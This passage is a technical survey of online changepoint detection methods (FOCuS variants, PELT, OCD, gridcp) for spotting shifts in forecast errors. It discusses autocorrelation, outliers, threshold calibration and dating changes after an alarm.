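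Yang, Eckley and Fearnhead (2024), in *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks*, name two corrections, using the long-run variance in the statistic or raising the threshold. Dividing the GLR statistic by 3 has the same effect as tripling the threshold. With either change, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 93 observations to detect instead of 31.

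This correction is stricter than necessary for large shifts, which show up in short stretches of errors. With $\phi=0.5$, the variance of a sum divided by its length is 1 for a single error, 1.5 for two errors, 2.2 for five and 2.6 for ten, so dividing by 3 throughout penalises short stretches too heavily.

The long-run variance is also hard to estimate from a short training period. A common estimator sums the sample autocovariances with weights that fall to zero at a chosen lag. With 123 errors, a cut-off of ten lags and $\phi=0.5$, it averages about 2.6 when the true value is 3, and its standard error is about a third of its value.

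Setting the threshold by simulation avoids having to estimate the long-run variance. The forecaster resamples the training errors in blocks of consecutive days, which keeps the autocorrelation and outliers within each block. With 14-day blocks, the ratio of long-run variance to ordinary variance in the resampled errors is about 2.7 when the true ratio is 3.

### Whitening

Whitening removes the autocorrelation before detection. For an AR(1) process with mean zero and coefficient $\rho$, it replaces each value $x_t$ with

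$$y_t=x_t-\rho x_{t-1}.$$

The term $\rho x_{t-1}$ is the autoregression's forecast of $x_t$, so $y_t$ is its one-step error. Running FOCuS on a whitened series therefore monitors the one-step errors of an autoregression. If $x_t$ is already a forecast error, the autoregression is a second model that forecasts the errors of the first.

Whitening shrinks a lasting shift to $1-\rho$ of its size, as in the earlier example of an AR(1) forecaster. Evidence of the shift eventually grows at the same rate as with the long-run variance correction, so whitening does not make small shifts easier to find. It also makes the date of the change less clear. Grantham and colleagues' offline method whitens the data and then searches the dates around each changepoint again.

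### AR(p)-FOCuS

Even after whitening, the first residual following a shift contains the full shift. With $\rho=0.8$, each later residual contains a fifth of the shift and provides a twenty-fifth as much evidence as the first. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) makes a related point about offline detection, where positive autocorrelation across a changepoint helps reveal the change.

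Ordinary FOCuS assumes that the mean is constant after a change, so it averages the large first residual with the small ones that follow. Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, built AR(p)-FOCuS to use the correct pattern. For an autoregression on the last $p$ values, the residual $i$ steps after a shift of size $\mu$ averages $v_i\mu$, where

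$$v_1=1,\qquad v_i=1-\rho_1-\dots-\rho_{\min(i-1,\,p)}\quad\text{for }i>1.$$

With a known baseline, the evidence for a change after observation $s$ is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\,y_{s+i}\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

If $\rho$ is zero, every $v_i$ is 1 and this is the ordinary GLR formula. The program calculates the evidence separately for the $p$ most recent start times, whose weights are still changing. For older start times the weight is constant, so the FOCuS rule for discarding start times still applies. In simulations the program stored about $\log t$ curves at time $t$, whatever the autocorrelation.

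The next table shows how much the first residual contributes to detecting a shift in an AR(1) series. The calculation assumes a known baseline and a threshold of 31, and ignores noise. The shift is five times the standard deviation of the new noise at each step.

| $\rho$ | Shift in standard deviations of $x_t$ | Delay with long-run variance | Delay with whitening and FOCuS | Delay with AR(p)-FOCuS |
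|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 31 | 23 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 1.6 | 496 | 458 | 97 |

AR(p)-FOCuS detects a shift $1/(1-\rho)^2-1$ observations sooner than the long-run variance method, whatever the size of the shift. With $\rho=0.8$, the difference is 24 observations. That is most of the delay for the large shift in the table, but only 3% of the delay of about 775 observations for a shift of one standard deviation of the innovations.

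### Simulations and telecommunications data

Fan and colleagues compared FOCuS on the raw data, FOCuS on whitened data, and AR(p)-FOCuS on series of 10,000 observations with a shift of 5 after observation 5,000. Each detector estimated the baseline mean as it ran, with a threshold set to give a 5% probability of a false alarm over the whole series. Each setting was repeated 100 times. With known coefficients, the three performed about equally well when autocorrelation was weak, but AR(p)-FOCuS increasingly outperformed the other two as autocorrelation became stronger.

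When the coefficients were estimated from a short training period and the autocorrelation was strong, AR(p)-FOCuS detected changes more slowly than FOCuS on the raw data. This is because small errors in $\rho$ have large effects when $\rho$ is near 1. If the true coefficient is 0.95, an estimate from 100 observations will typically lie between 0.92 and 0.98, and the implied long-run variance then ranges from 156 to 2,500 times the variance of the new noise.

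The number of lags was less of a problem. With 4,000 training observations, assuming too many lags hurt performance only a little, while assuming too few hurt it more. Choosing the number with AIC worked almost as well as knowing it. Correcting for autocorrelation that does not exist can make a detector miss small shifts. On independent noise, a detector that assumed even a moderate AR(1) coefficient almost never found a shift of 0.5. With an assumed coefficient of 0.9, it still found most shifts of 5.

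Fan and colleagues also monitored three series of about 800,000 measurements each from telecommunications network devices. They estimated the autoregression from 1,000 observations and set thresholds for a 1% probability of a false alarm in a million observations. The detectors restarted after every alarm.

| Series | Changes found: raw FOCuS | Changes found: whitened FOCuS | Changes found: AR(p)-FOCuS | Average delay on shared changes: raw FOCuS | Average delay on shared changes: AR(p)-FOCuS |
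|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 889 | 3,100 | 4,030 | 29.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 813 | 2,672 | 2,697 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1,340 | 2,519 | 2,890 | 42.0 | 6.4 |

The delays cover only changes that both detectors found and dated within ten observations of each other. Raw FOCuS was slow because the autocorrelation required a higher threshold, and it often missed the return to normal after a brief dip. Nobody knows the true changes in these series, so the larger counts do not prove better detection. AR(p)-FOCuS found a change about every 200 observations in the first series. Some of these could be false alarms if an autoregression fitted to 1,000 observations describes the other 799,000 poorly.

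AR(p)-FOCuS can take forecast errors that are still autocorrelated as direct input. If the forecasts already come from an autoregression, the errors are already whitened, so AR(p)-FOCuS needs the seasonally adjusted data and the autoregression's coefficients instead. This second approach would have been impossible with the Royal Mail series, which contained only errors.

### Outliers and a capped loss

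Heavy tails make it more likely that a single error will trigger a false alarm. At a threshold of 31, an error of 5.6 standard deviations is enough. Errors this large almost never occur under the normal distribution, but they occur about once in 1,200 observations under a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model for heavy-tailed data.

A minimum segment length reduces this risk. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, found that false positives cluster near the beginning and end of a record even when the noise is normal, and that a minimum segment length allows a lower threshold. An online detector can impose one by ignoring candidate segments that contain fewer than three errors. A single outlier must then reach 9.6 standard deviations to raise an alarm, and detecting a very large shift takes up to two observations longer.

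Robust FOCuS, which Romano and colleagues introduced with the original algorithm, limits the influence of every error. It replaces the squared distance between an error and the supposed mean with

$$\min\{(e_t-\mu)^2,\;K\},$$

known as the biweight loss. No error can then add more than $K$ to the evidence. With $K=9$ and a threshold of 31, an alarm needs at least four errors, however extreme they are.

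The cap loses little evidence when shifts are small. For normal errors and $K=9$, a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.95 units of evidence per observation instead of 1, while a shift of three standard deviations gives 6.1 instead of 9. The cap also slows the program, but in tests the running time still grew about linearly with the length of the series.

Romano and colleagues tested robust FOCuS on time series of Amazon cloud servers' processor use from the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, in which experts had marked the anomalies. The first 15% of each series contained no anomalies, so they used it for tuning. They set the cap from the largest value that a box plot would not mark as an outlier, and the first threshold at 1.5 times the highest statistic in this period. They compared robust FOCuS with Numenta HTM, a neural network method that had the best previous results on these data.

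| | Robust FOCuS | Numenta HTM |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| False detections | 7 | 13 |
| Time for 3,000 observations | about 2 milliseconds | about 4 minutes |

The paper defines precision as the share of anomalies found and recall as the share of detections that were correct, the reverse of the usual definitions. Robust FOCuS scored higher on both, so the swap does not change which method did better. The neural network detected most anomalies slightly sooner. The scoring was lenient for both methods because it counted any detection within 5% of the series length on either side of an anomaly as correct.

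### Nonparametric FOCuS

Robust FOCuS still tests only for a change in the mean. *A Log-Linear Non-Parametric Online Changepoint Detection Algorithm based on Functional Pruning* (Romano, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2023) presents a version that can detect any change in the distribution.

1. Choose several levels, which are quantiles of the training errors.
2. For each level, record a 1 if the new error is at or below it and a 0 otherwise.
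3. Run the yes/no version of FOCuS on each of these series.
4. Raise an alarm if the sum of the statistics or the largest of them reaches its own threshold.

The sum reacts faster to small changes that affect most of the distribution, and the maximum reacts faster to a large change in one part, such as the upper tail. The levels follow the spacing that Haynes and colleagues used for nonparametric PELT. With 100 training errors and five levels, they are the 1.4%, 11%, 50%, 89% and 98.6% quantiles. Using more than about 15 levels brought little improvement. The method needs no variance estimate, because rescaling all the errors and levels leaves the zeros and ones unchanged.

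Each level discards information. When the mean of normal errors shifts by one standard deviation, the median alone gives about 0.51 units of evidence per observation instead of 1. Using several levels recovers most of the lost information. The next table shows average delays from 100 simulated series for each kind of change. The average run length is 10,000, the training period is 100 observations and the change occurs after observation 1,500.

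| Change | Robust FOCuS | Nonparametric FOCuS |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of normal data rises by one standard deviation | 22.1 | 22.3 |
| Spread of very heavy-tailed (Cauchy) data grows fivefold | over 1,000 | 34 |
| Data switch from mostly near 0 to mostly near 10 | over 1,000 | 45 |
| A fifth of the values rise by 10 on average | over 1,000 | 47 |
| Mean shifts in a strongly autocorrelated series | over 1,000 | 88 |
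| A regular wave in the data fades away | over 1,000 | 166 |

On normal data, the nonparametric version performed almost as well as the parametric one. The fourth row shows a danger of capping the loss. The average rises by 2, but robust FOCuS treats the raised values as outliers. An office that received a huge surplus of parcels one day in five would want an alarm. However, the table puts robust FOCuS at a disadvantage because it omits the case the method was designed for, a shift in the mean of independent errors with occasional outliers.

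The same study also monitored signal loss on optical communication lines, using 85 series without changes to set the thresholds. In the examples shown, ordinary FOCuS was the slowest of three methods to detect changes, even when the level itself jumped, because heavy tails in the training data had raised its threshold.

Nonparametric FOCuS still assumes independent errors. When errors are autocorrelated, its thresholds have to come from simulations that keep the dependence, and detection takes longer.

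### Volatility clustering

Errors can be uncorrelated and still alternate between periods of low and high variance. The squared errors are then autocorrelated, and a detector that assumes a fixed variance raises false alarms in the high-variance periods. The usual remedy is to divide each error by a running estimate of the standard deviation. If this estimate measures the spread around the old baseline, a bias inflates it and becomes harder to detect. After a shift of one standard deviation, the estimated variance approaches twice the true variance, which doubles the detection delay from 31 to about 62 observations. Measuring the spread around a short moving average of the errors avoids most of the added delay.

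Sometimes the forecaster knows in advance which days will have more variable errors, such as those before Christmas. A day with twice the usual standard deviation should then get a quarter of the usual weight when testing for a bias of a given number of parcels. The *lambda* argument in the *focus* package from Romano and colleagues can hold these weights.

Turbulence can also cause a burst of alarms if the detector restarts after each alarm. For the server data, Romano and colleagues raised the threshold after every alarm, by a larger factor when alarms came close together. For example, with alarms at observations 900 and 1,000, the factor is $\log 1000/\log 100=1.5$.

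### Leftover seasonality and slow drift

A weekly pattern in the errors has little effect on a detector for shifts in the mean because it cancels out over each full week, but a yearly pattern can look like a shift for months. If the mean error follows a sine wave with amplitude $A$ standard deviations and a period of $P$ observations, it raises the GLR statistic to about $0.23PA^2$, ignoring noise. With an amplitude of half a standard deviation, the statistic reaches about 0.4 for a weekly wave and 21 for a yearly wave. At a threshold of 17, the yearly wave would cause an alarm every year.

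The forecaster can remove a weekly pattern by subtracting each weekday's average training error. Removing a yearly pattern requires several years of errors or better seasonal terms in the forecasting model.

Slow drift has the same effect as a long wave. The *focus* package's *anomaly_intensity* setting can prevent the resulting alarms by ignoring shifts below a minimum size. In the package paper's example, two short disruptions occur against a background wave with an amplitude of 0.8 and a period of 400 observations. By the formula above, the wave alone raises the statistic to about 59. With a minimum size above 0.8, the wave no longer affected the statistic, which still showed both disruptions.

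However, a drifting error means the forecasts are becoming biased, and a forecaster who could correct the bias should want that alarm. Running one detector with the minimum and one without separates the two kinds of alarm.

### Scheduled retraining

Many organisations retrain their forecasting models every week or month. Each new version can have a different average error and variance, so the old baseline no longer applies. If the old model had a constant bias of 0.3 standard deviations and the new one has none, the detector raises an alarm after about 340 observations at a threshold of 31, even though the forecasts have improved.

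Restarting the detector at each retraining avoids this but discards the evidence collected so far. With monthly retraining, the detector never has more than about 30 errors, so it would usually miss any shift smaller than one standard deviation. A better approach is to estimate a separate baseline for each version of the model and keep the detector running. The forecaster runs each new version on recent days outside its training data, then standardises its later errors with the mean and variance of its errors on those days.

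Retraining can also hide a change, because the new version learns from data collected after the change. The forecaster can keep an old version running unchanged and monitor its errors as well. The old version's baseline stays fixed, so an alarm on that version alone suggests that the process has changed and that retraining has adapted the forecasts to the change.

Restarting is especially awkward for nonparametric FOCuS, which needs new levels each time and cannot detect changes while it collects them. Romano, Eckley and Fearnhead suggest storing a rolling window of recent errors and taking the levels from it immediately. If the alarm comes 20 observations after a change and the window holds 100 errors, 80 of them are from before the change, so the forecaster should update the levels once enough new errors have arrived.

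## PELT and the online detectors compared on delay, false alarms and cost

A forecaster who has used PELT to clean the history could rerun it after every new forecast error and raise an alarm the first time it reports a changepoint. With PELT's usual penalties, this produces too many false alarms. If the penalty equals the FOCuS threshold, the two methods raise their first alarm at the same observation, but FOCuS needs far less computation.

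### Why rerun PELT and FOCuS raise the same first alarm

Let $C(s,t)$ be the cost of treating errors $s+1$ to $t$ as one segment. A change after observation $s$ lowers the cost of the first $t$ errors by

$$G(s,t)=C(0,t)-C(0,s)-C(s,t).$$

For a change in mean and errors with variance one, this is the statistic that FOCuS maximises over $s$ when the baseline is unknown.

If $G(s,n)$ exceeds the penalty $\beta$ for some $s$, one change gives a lower penalised cost than none, so PELT reports at least one. If PELT is rerun after each observation, it therefore raises its first alarm no later than FOCuS with threshold $\beta$.

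PELT sometimes reports changes even when no single change lowers the cost by more than the penalty. For example, if 100 errors are all 0 except for observations 41 to 50, which are 3, the best single change lowers the cost by 9, less than a penalty of 23. Two changes, after observations 40 and 50, lower it by 81, more than their combined penalty of 46. PELT therefore reports both, although the FOCuS statistic at observation 100 is only 9.

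FOCuS would have raised an alarm long before, however. At observation 43, the third raised error, its statistic was already 25.1. The same holds for any set of changes that PELT reports. If they are at $\tau_1<\dots<\tau_k$ and $\tau_{k+1}=n$, the total reduction in cost is

$$C(0,n)-\sum_{j=0}^{k}C(\tau_j,\tau_{j+1})=\sum_{j=1}^{k}G(\tau_j,\tau_{j+1}),\qquad \tau_0=0.$$

Each term on the right is a single-change comparison at an earlier observation or at the current one. In the example, the change after observation 40 contributes 72 at observation 50, and the change after observation 50 contributes 9 at observation 100. PELT reports $k$ changes only if the total exceeds $k\beta$, so at least one term must exceed $\beta$. FOCuS raised an alarm no later than the observation where that term exceeded $\beta$. Since neither method can be later than the other, they raise their first alarms at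 the same observation.

This result assumes that PELT runs after every observation and that both methods start from the same point. Rerunning PELT weekly can delay detection by up to six days. The penalty must not fall over time. The result also holds for other costs that add up over segments, such as the cost for a change in variance, if the online statistic uses the same cost. If PELT has a minimum segment length, the online detector must also ignore shorter segments.

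### Why the usual penalty is too low

The BIC penalty for a change in mean is $2\log n$, or 23.0 for 100,000 errors. For upward shifts only, the simulated threshold for a 1% false alarm probability over the same number of errors was 31.2. A detector that looks for shifts in both directions needs a threshold of about 32.6.

Lowering the threshold from 31.2 to 23.0 makes false alarms about 60 times more frequent, and looking for downward shifts as well doubles that rate. With both changes, the expected number of false alarms over 100,000 independent normal errors is about 1.2, and the probability of at least one is about 70%.

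A single run of PELT over the same errors, with the same penalty, would have less than a one in a thousand chance of reporting a false change. The theory behind the penalty also concerns a single run. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that, with the BIC penalty, the probability of finding the correct number of changes approaches one as the record grows. This is practically the smallest penalty for which their argument works, which is useful offline because a lower penalty finds more of the real changes. Rerunning PELT 100,000 times creates 100,000 opportunities for a false change.

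The problem is worse if the analyst recalculates the penalty for each day's record, because the penalty is then only 9.2 on day 100 and rises to 15.0 by day 1,825. The probability of a false alarm on day $n$ is roughly $1/n$, and the sum of these probabilities grows without limit. The probability of at least one false alarm between day 100 and day 1,825 is above 90%.

Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that a test designed for a single use will eventually signal a break that does not exist if analysts repeat it whenever new data arrive. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a standardised sum of random errors eventually passes any fixed limit. The Bank of England's *multivariate methods for monitoring structural change* raises the same objection to repeating a 5% test every period to look for changes that could affect inflation.

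The usual corrections for multiple tests are too strict here because neighbouring tests share nearly all their data, which makes a false alarm over a fortnight less likely than if the tests were independent. With 14 independent daily tests, a 5% level would give at least one false alarm in 51% of fortnights. To limit this to 10%, the Bonferroni correction would set the daily level at 0.71% and the Šidák correction at 0.75%.

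Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026) measured this effect in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*. After a run-in of 30 days, their detector looked for a change in the last seven days in one or ten streams of independent normal data. They simulated 1,000 series without a change and used them to set the cutoff for a false alarm probability of 10% or 20% over 7 or 14 days. In 1,000 new series, this cutoff gave false alarm rates close to the targets. An unadjusted 5% test gave too many false alarms, especially over 14 days. The Bonferroni and Šidák corrections often gave fewer false alarms than intended and detected fewer real shifts.

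The test series came from the same distribution as the calibration series, so the experiment does not show how the cutoff performs when real errors differ from the simulated ones. PELT's penalty needs the same kind of calibration, which FOCuS can provide with little computation. FOCuS for an unknown baseline and rerun PELT raise their first alarms at the same time, so a threshold simulated with FOCuS is also the right penalty for rerun PELT.

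### Changes that PELT withdraws

PELT finds the best segmentation of the record so far, so a changepoint it reports may disappear when new data arrive. Suppose that 100 errors of 0 are followed by eight errors of 1.8. With a penalty of 23, PELT reports a change after observation 100, because the change lowers the cost by 24.0. If the next error is 0, the reduction falls to 21.1 and PELT reports no change.

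Chen and colleagues define an online procedure as a series of yes/no decisions that can switch from no to yes but never back. Rerunning PELT as new data arrive meets this definition only if the forecaster treats the first reported change as final.

The forecaster could instead wait and act only if PELT still reports the change a week later. This removes some false alarms but delays every real alarm by seven days. Raising the penalty by 7 also delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by about seven days, and makes false alarms about 33 times rarer. For a shift of two standard deviations, the higher penalty adds less than two days. Waiting is better only for small shifts, since at half a standard deviation the higher penalty adds 28 days. The simulation that sets the penalty should use the same rule as the forecaster.

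PELT is useful for dating changes because it fits them all together and can correct earlier dates as more forecast errors arrive. FOCuS assumes a single change, so its estimated date can be wrong if there have been several. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz give an example with 200 observations and changes at 80, 100 and 120, in which the single-change statistic peaks near observation 30.

### Extending PELT one error at a time

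PELT's recursion runs forward in time, so the program can keep its earlier results and surviving candidates and add one step for each new error. It raises an alarm if the new best cost, $F(n)$, is lower than the cost of a single segment, $C(0,n)$. For the last of the six example errors, the update calculates three segment costs instead of the 15 in a full run. The stored values depend on the penalty, so the forecaster has to fix the penalty in advance. Changing it each day to match the BIC would mean recalculating everything.

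*PELT.online.update* (Connell and Killick) documents an R function that works this way. It takes the previous results and a batch of new data, and returns the changepoints for the whole record so far. *changepoint.online-package* (Connell, Killick and Nunes, 2020) lists the function in version 0.1.1 of an R package. By default, the package's function for changes in mean sets the penalty to the number of observations in the first batch. With 123 training errors, the penalty would be 123, and a shift of one standard deviation immediately afterwards would usually go undetected because the evidence for it could not exceed 123 on average.

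Connell writes in *changepoint.online* that the package began as a project to bring the accuracy of offline methods to online use. PELT raises the first alarm at the same time as FOCuS, so its benefits are in dating changes and handling several of them.

PELT's disadvantage is the computation it needs during quiet periods, when it discards almost no candidates. The table compares its work per forecast error with the upper limit on the average number of candidates FOCuS checks when it looks for changes in both directions and the baseline is unknown.

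| Errors since the last change | PELT candidates per new error | FOCuS candidates per new error |
|---|---|---|
| 365 (one year of daily errors) | 365 | 14 |
| 1,825 (five years of daily errors) | 1,825 | 17 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 25 |
| 31.5 million (one year of errors every second) | 31.5 million | 37 |

For daily data, even PELT needs too few checks for speed to matter. With an error every second, PELT would need about 31.5 million checks a second after one year, and about 750 megabytes just to store three numbers for each past error. FOCuS would still need at most 37 checks a second on average. *Online Structural Change-point Detection of High-dimensional Streaming Data* (2020) uses PELT's recursion to monitor many streams and describes the average computation per step as constant under mild conditions. Those conditions require changes to keep occurring at a steady rate, which a forecaster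 would not want.

With 100 streams, OCD updates at most 160,000 sums per observation, however long the record is. If PELT were extended to 100 streams by summing its cost function over them, each observation would take about 100 calculations per candidate changepoint, and the total would exceed OCD's maximum after about 1,600 observations without a change.

Running PELT only on the most recent errors limits the computation, but also the shifts it can find. In a window of $w$ errors, splitting at a shift of $d$ standard deviations lowers the total segment cost by at most $wd^2/4$ on average, when the shift is in the middle of the window. With 365 errors and a penalty of 17.6, PELT usually misses shifts smaller than about 0.44 standard deviations, however long they last. Moving the window also changes its first error, so the stored costs can't be reused and each day's run needs up to 66,795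 segment costs instead of 365.

*gridcp* runs offline tests online in another way. It uses the whole history but checks only a few possible changepoints, close together near the present and further apart in the past. If a change happened $m$ observations ago, and $m$ is at most half the length of the record, the grid always contains a point between $m/2$ and $m$ observations back. All the errors after that point come from after the change, so the test has at least about half of the evidence and the delay at most roughly doubles. The number of points grows only with $\log n$. Each new grid contains only points from the previous one and the newest observation, so the program can delete the other running sums. The package includes nine tests, some for changes in covariance or regression coefficients.

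### Comparing the methods fairly

No published experiment seems to compare rerun or windowed PELT with online detectors at equal false alarm rates. Killick and colleagues tested how well PELT dates changes, while Romano and colleagues tested how quickly FOCuS detects them.

Comparing the methods at their usual settings would be misleading. At a penalty of 23, PELT would detect a shift of one standard deviation after about 23 observations, while FOCuS, at a threshold of 32.6, would take about 33. PELT would look 30% faster, but only because its setting allows many more false alarms.

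Treating the baseline differently can also reverse a ranking. Romano and colleagues compared OCD with the simpler option of running FOCuS separately on each of 100 streams. Both methods had an average run length of 5,000, and the change came after 200 observations. The table gives average delays for a change of total size 1.

| Affected streams | OCD, baseline known | FOCuS, baseline known | OCD, baseline from 500 errors | FOCuS, baseline unknown |
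|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 25 | 131 | 27 |
| 10 | 51 | 60 | 259 | 69 |
| 100 | 64 | 130 | 676 | 190 |

OCD was twice as fast as FOCuS with a known baseline when all 100 streams changed, but FOCuS was more than three times as fast with an estimated baseline, even though it had seen only 200 errors before the change. Comparing PELT with an online detector would be just as lopsided if the detector were given the true baseline and PELT had to estimate it.

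*CHASM* (2026) evaluates detectors' speed separately from how accurately they find changes. It measures speed by the average time to a false alarm and the average delay. A fair test of PELT could do the same in six steps.

1. Generate one set of series without changes, from a normal distribution or by resampling blocks of real errors, and give the same series to every method.
2. Set each method's threshold or penalty to give the same average run length, counting PELT's first reported change as a false alarm even if PELT later withdraws it.
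3. Add shifts of several sizes, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations, after both short and long histories. Include some brief disruptions and some series with two changes.
4. Record the average delay for each size. Report false alarms before the change separately, and count a missed change as a delay lasting to the end of the series.
5. Measure the error in the estimated date separately, both at the alarm and again after, say, 30 more observations.
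6. Measure running time and memory with all the methods in the same programming language.

The number of runs also affects how precisely the average delay is estimated. For a shift of one standard deviation and a threshold of 17, individual delays average 17 with a standard deviation of about 8. The standard error of the average is therefore about 5% with 100 runs and 1.5% with 1,000. Giving every method the same series makes smaller differences visible, because the same noise affects all of them.

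The first alarm is already known to come at the same time on every series for rerun PELT and FOCuS with an unknown baseline, so any difference would indicate a programming error or an unequal setting. The experiment would still be useful for comparing the two methods on dates, later changes and computing time, and for comparing them with OCD and multivariate FOCuS.

### Which method to use

The delays in the next table are for a total change of size 1 and an average run length of 5,000, which for a single stream corresponds to a threshold of about 17.6. The delays for multivariate FOCuS and OCD come from the earlier simulations with 100 streams. The lower number is for a change in one stream, and the higher number is for a change in all of them.

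| | PELT | FOCuS | Multivariate FOCuS | OCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Divide a stored record into segments | Monitor one stream | Monitor several streams | Monitor many streams |
| Baseline | None needed | Known or unknown | Known or unknown | Known, or estimated from a very long training period |
| Changes handled | Any number together | One, then restart | One, then restart | One, then restart |
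| False alarm control | Only with a simulated penalty | Simulated threshold | Simulated thresholds | Simulated thresholds, or proven but conservative ones |
| Delay, baseline known | Not applicable | About 18 | 28 to 69 | 39 to 68 |
| Delay, baseline unknown | About 18 if rerun, after 1,000 clean errors | About 18 after 1,000 clean errors | 28 to 76 after 1,000 clean errors | 317 to 1,466 with 250 training errors |
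| Work for observation $n$ | Up to $n$ checks | About $\log n$ checks | About $(\log n)^p$ for $p$ streams, or less with small groups | Fixed, about $p^2\log p$ |

PELT is the right choice for a finished record, such as the errors a forecaster will use to estimate a baseline. An office with daily errors and a working PELT script can also use it for monitoring. The office should fix the penalty at a simulated value and treat the first reported change as final. For a rate of one false alarm in ten years, the penalty is about 17. The BIC penalty for a one-year record is 11.8, which would produce a false alarm about every nine months.

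For a single new stream, FOCuS with an unknown baseline is the better default. The known-baseline version has an advantage only when the training period is long compared with the time the detector will run, or when the forecaster wants to detect departures from a fixed standard, such as zero bias.

For several related forecasts, multivariate FOCuS is usually the safest choice because it does not need precise baselines. OCD suits streams that produce thousands of errors before monitoring begins, such as readings taken every second, and equipment with strict memory limits. Its sparse statistic also gives it an advantage over Romano and colleagues' *focus* package when a change affects about ten of 100 streams.

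The available packages also differ in their tools for setting thresholds. According to *gridcp*, the *ocd* package calibrates only the average run length, and the *focus* package has no calibration tools, so forecasters who use it have to write their own calibration simulation. *gridcp* can calibrate either the average run length or the false alarm probability by simulation, and it can resample real errors when the forecaster has no reliable model of them.

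## What to do after an alarm

An alarm means that recent errors no longer fit the baseline. The forecaster then has to work out from a short stretch of errors when the change happened, what caused it and whether the forecasts need correcting. After that, the detector needs a new baseline.

### Dating the change

When FOCuS raises an alarm, it also estimates when the change happened. Romano and colleagues use the start time with the largest GLR statistic, which is observation 3 in the six-error example. Few errors from after the change are available at that point, so noise can easily give a nearby date a larger statistic. For a shift of $d$ standard deviations, a standard offline formula gives a 95% interval of about $11/d^2$ observations on either side of the estimate, or 11 days each way for a shift of one standard deviation and 44 days for half that size. At a threshold of 17, a shift of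 one standard deviation raises an alarm after about 17 days, so an interval centred on the true change would start 11 days before it and cover about two-thirds of the time between the change and the alarm.

The estimated size of the shift is also unreliable. At a threshold of 17, an alarm after nine errors gives an estimated shift of at least 1.4 standard deviations, even if the true shift is 1, because a smaller average would not have reached the threshold. The estimate tends to be too high when the alarm comes early and too low when it comes late.

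FOCuS can also misestimate the shift when two changes come in quick succession. Suppose the errors average 0 for a year, 0.7 for the next 30 days and 2.5 after that. Without noise, FOCuS raises an alarm on the first day at 2.5, dates the change to the start of the 30 days and estimates a shift of 0.76. Correcting the forecasts by that amount would leave most of the bias. After a week at 2.5, PELT run on the same errors finds both changes and gives the right average for the last segment. The forecaster should therefore run PELT at the alarm and again a week or two later. The BIC penalty is high enough for these runs because they are occasional rather than daily.

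### Confidence intervals for the date

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct a set of plausible dates for the change after an alarm from any detector. They test every date up to the alarm as a possible changepoint and keep those that the test does not reject. The method needs only the detector's alarms, so it can be used with FOCuS.

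They prove that no such set of dates can contain the true date 95% of the time if the detector is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. After a false alarm, the true change is still in the future or never comes, so every date in the set is wrong. Their guarantee therefore covers only alarms that follow a real change. It requires stricter tests for later dates, because the permitted error rate is 5% multiplied by the probability that the detector runs that long without a false alarm. For a detector that averages one false alarm every ten years, the rate is 4.5% for a date one year into monitoring and 1.8% for a date ten years in.

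In simulations, the sets contained the true date slightly more often than guaranteed. The method needs a known baseline distribution or a further assumption about it. Saha and Ramdas (2026) remove this requirement in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*.

### The date and the affected streams after OCD

In *Inference in high-dimensional online changepoint detection*, Chen, Wang and Samworth (2023) use four steps to construct an interval after an OCD alarm without storing old errors.

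1. Find the anchor and assumed shift for which the other streams give the strongest evidence, and take the tail length $t$ from them.
2. Divide each other stream's sum over the tail by $\sqrt t$. Treat the stream as affected if the absolute result exceeds a cutoff by a small margin.
3. For each affected stream, find the largest assumed shift $b$ that its sum still supports after subtracting the cutoff.
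4. Start from that stream's own tail for $b$ and go back a further $\log(p/\alpha)/b^2$ observations, where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. The interval runs from the latest of these dates to the alarm.

With 100 streams and 95% confidence, the extra distance in step 4 is $7.6/b^2$ observations. The table shows averages over 2,000 simulations with 100 streams, an average run length of 30,000 and a change after 1,000 observations. The last two columns come from an offline method that Chen and colleagues ran on the stored data at the moment of the alarm.

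| Total size | Affected streams | Delay | Coverage | Interval length | Offline coverage | Offline length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 | 97.0% | 34 | 82.5% | 475 |
| 2 | 100 | 28 | 96.0% | 82 | 71.3% | 538 |
| 1 | 2 | 44 | 97.5% | 122 | 80.5% | 124 |
| 1 | 10 | 57 | 97.1% | 143 | 73.9% | 263 |
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 96.3% | 296 | 88.0% | 864 |

Coverage stayed between 94.5% and 98.3% in every setting, including those with 500 streams. The intervals were usually two to three times as long as the delay, so a daily forecaster who detects a change after six weeks may only be able to narrow its date to a four-month window. The offline method did badly because its theory assumes plenty of data on both sides of the change, and here the change was near the end of the record. It also tended to underestimate the size of the change, which lengthened its intervals.

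The interval depends on $\beta$, the smallest total change that the user wants to detect. With two affected streams and a total change of size 1, setting $\beta$ to half the true size lengthened the average interval from 122 to 309 observations. Setting it to twice the true size shortened the average interval to 66 observations, and coverage was still 95.8%.

Naming the affected streams takes a stricter cutoff in step 2, 3.9 instead of 1.4 for 100 streams. With this cutoff, the list almost never included an unaffected stream, and together with the anchor it contained all the clearly affected streams in at least 95% of runs. Chen and colleagues reached this coverage by collecting more data after the alarm, about 350 observations when five streams were affected and the change had a total size of 1. With daily data that takes about a year, which few offices could wait. A list made at the alarm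 is still unlikely to contain unaffected streams, but it will miss some affected ones.

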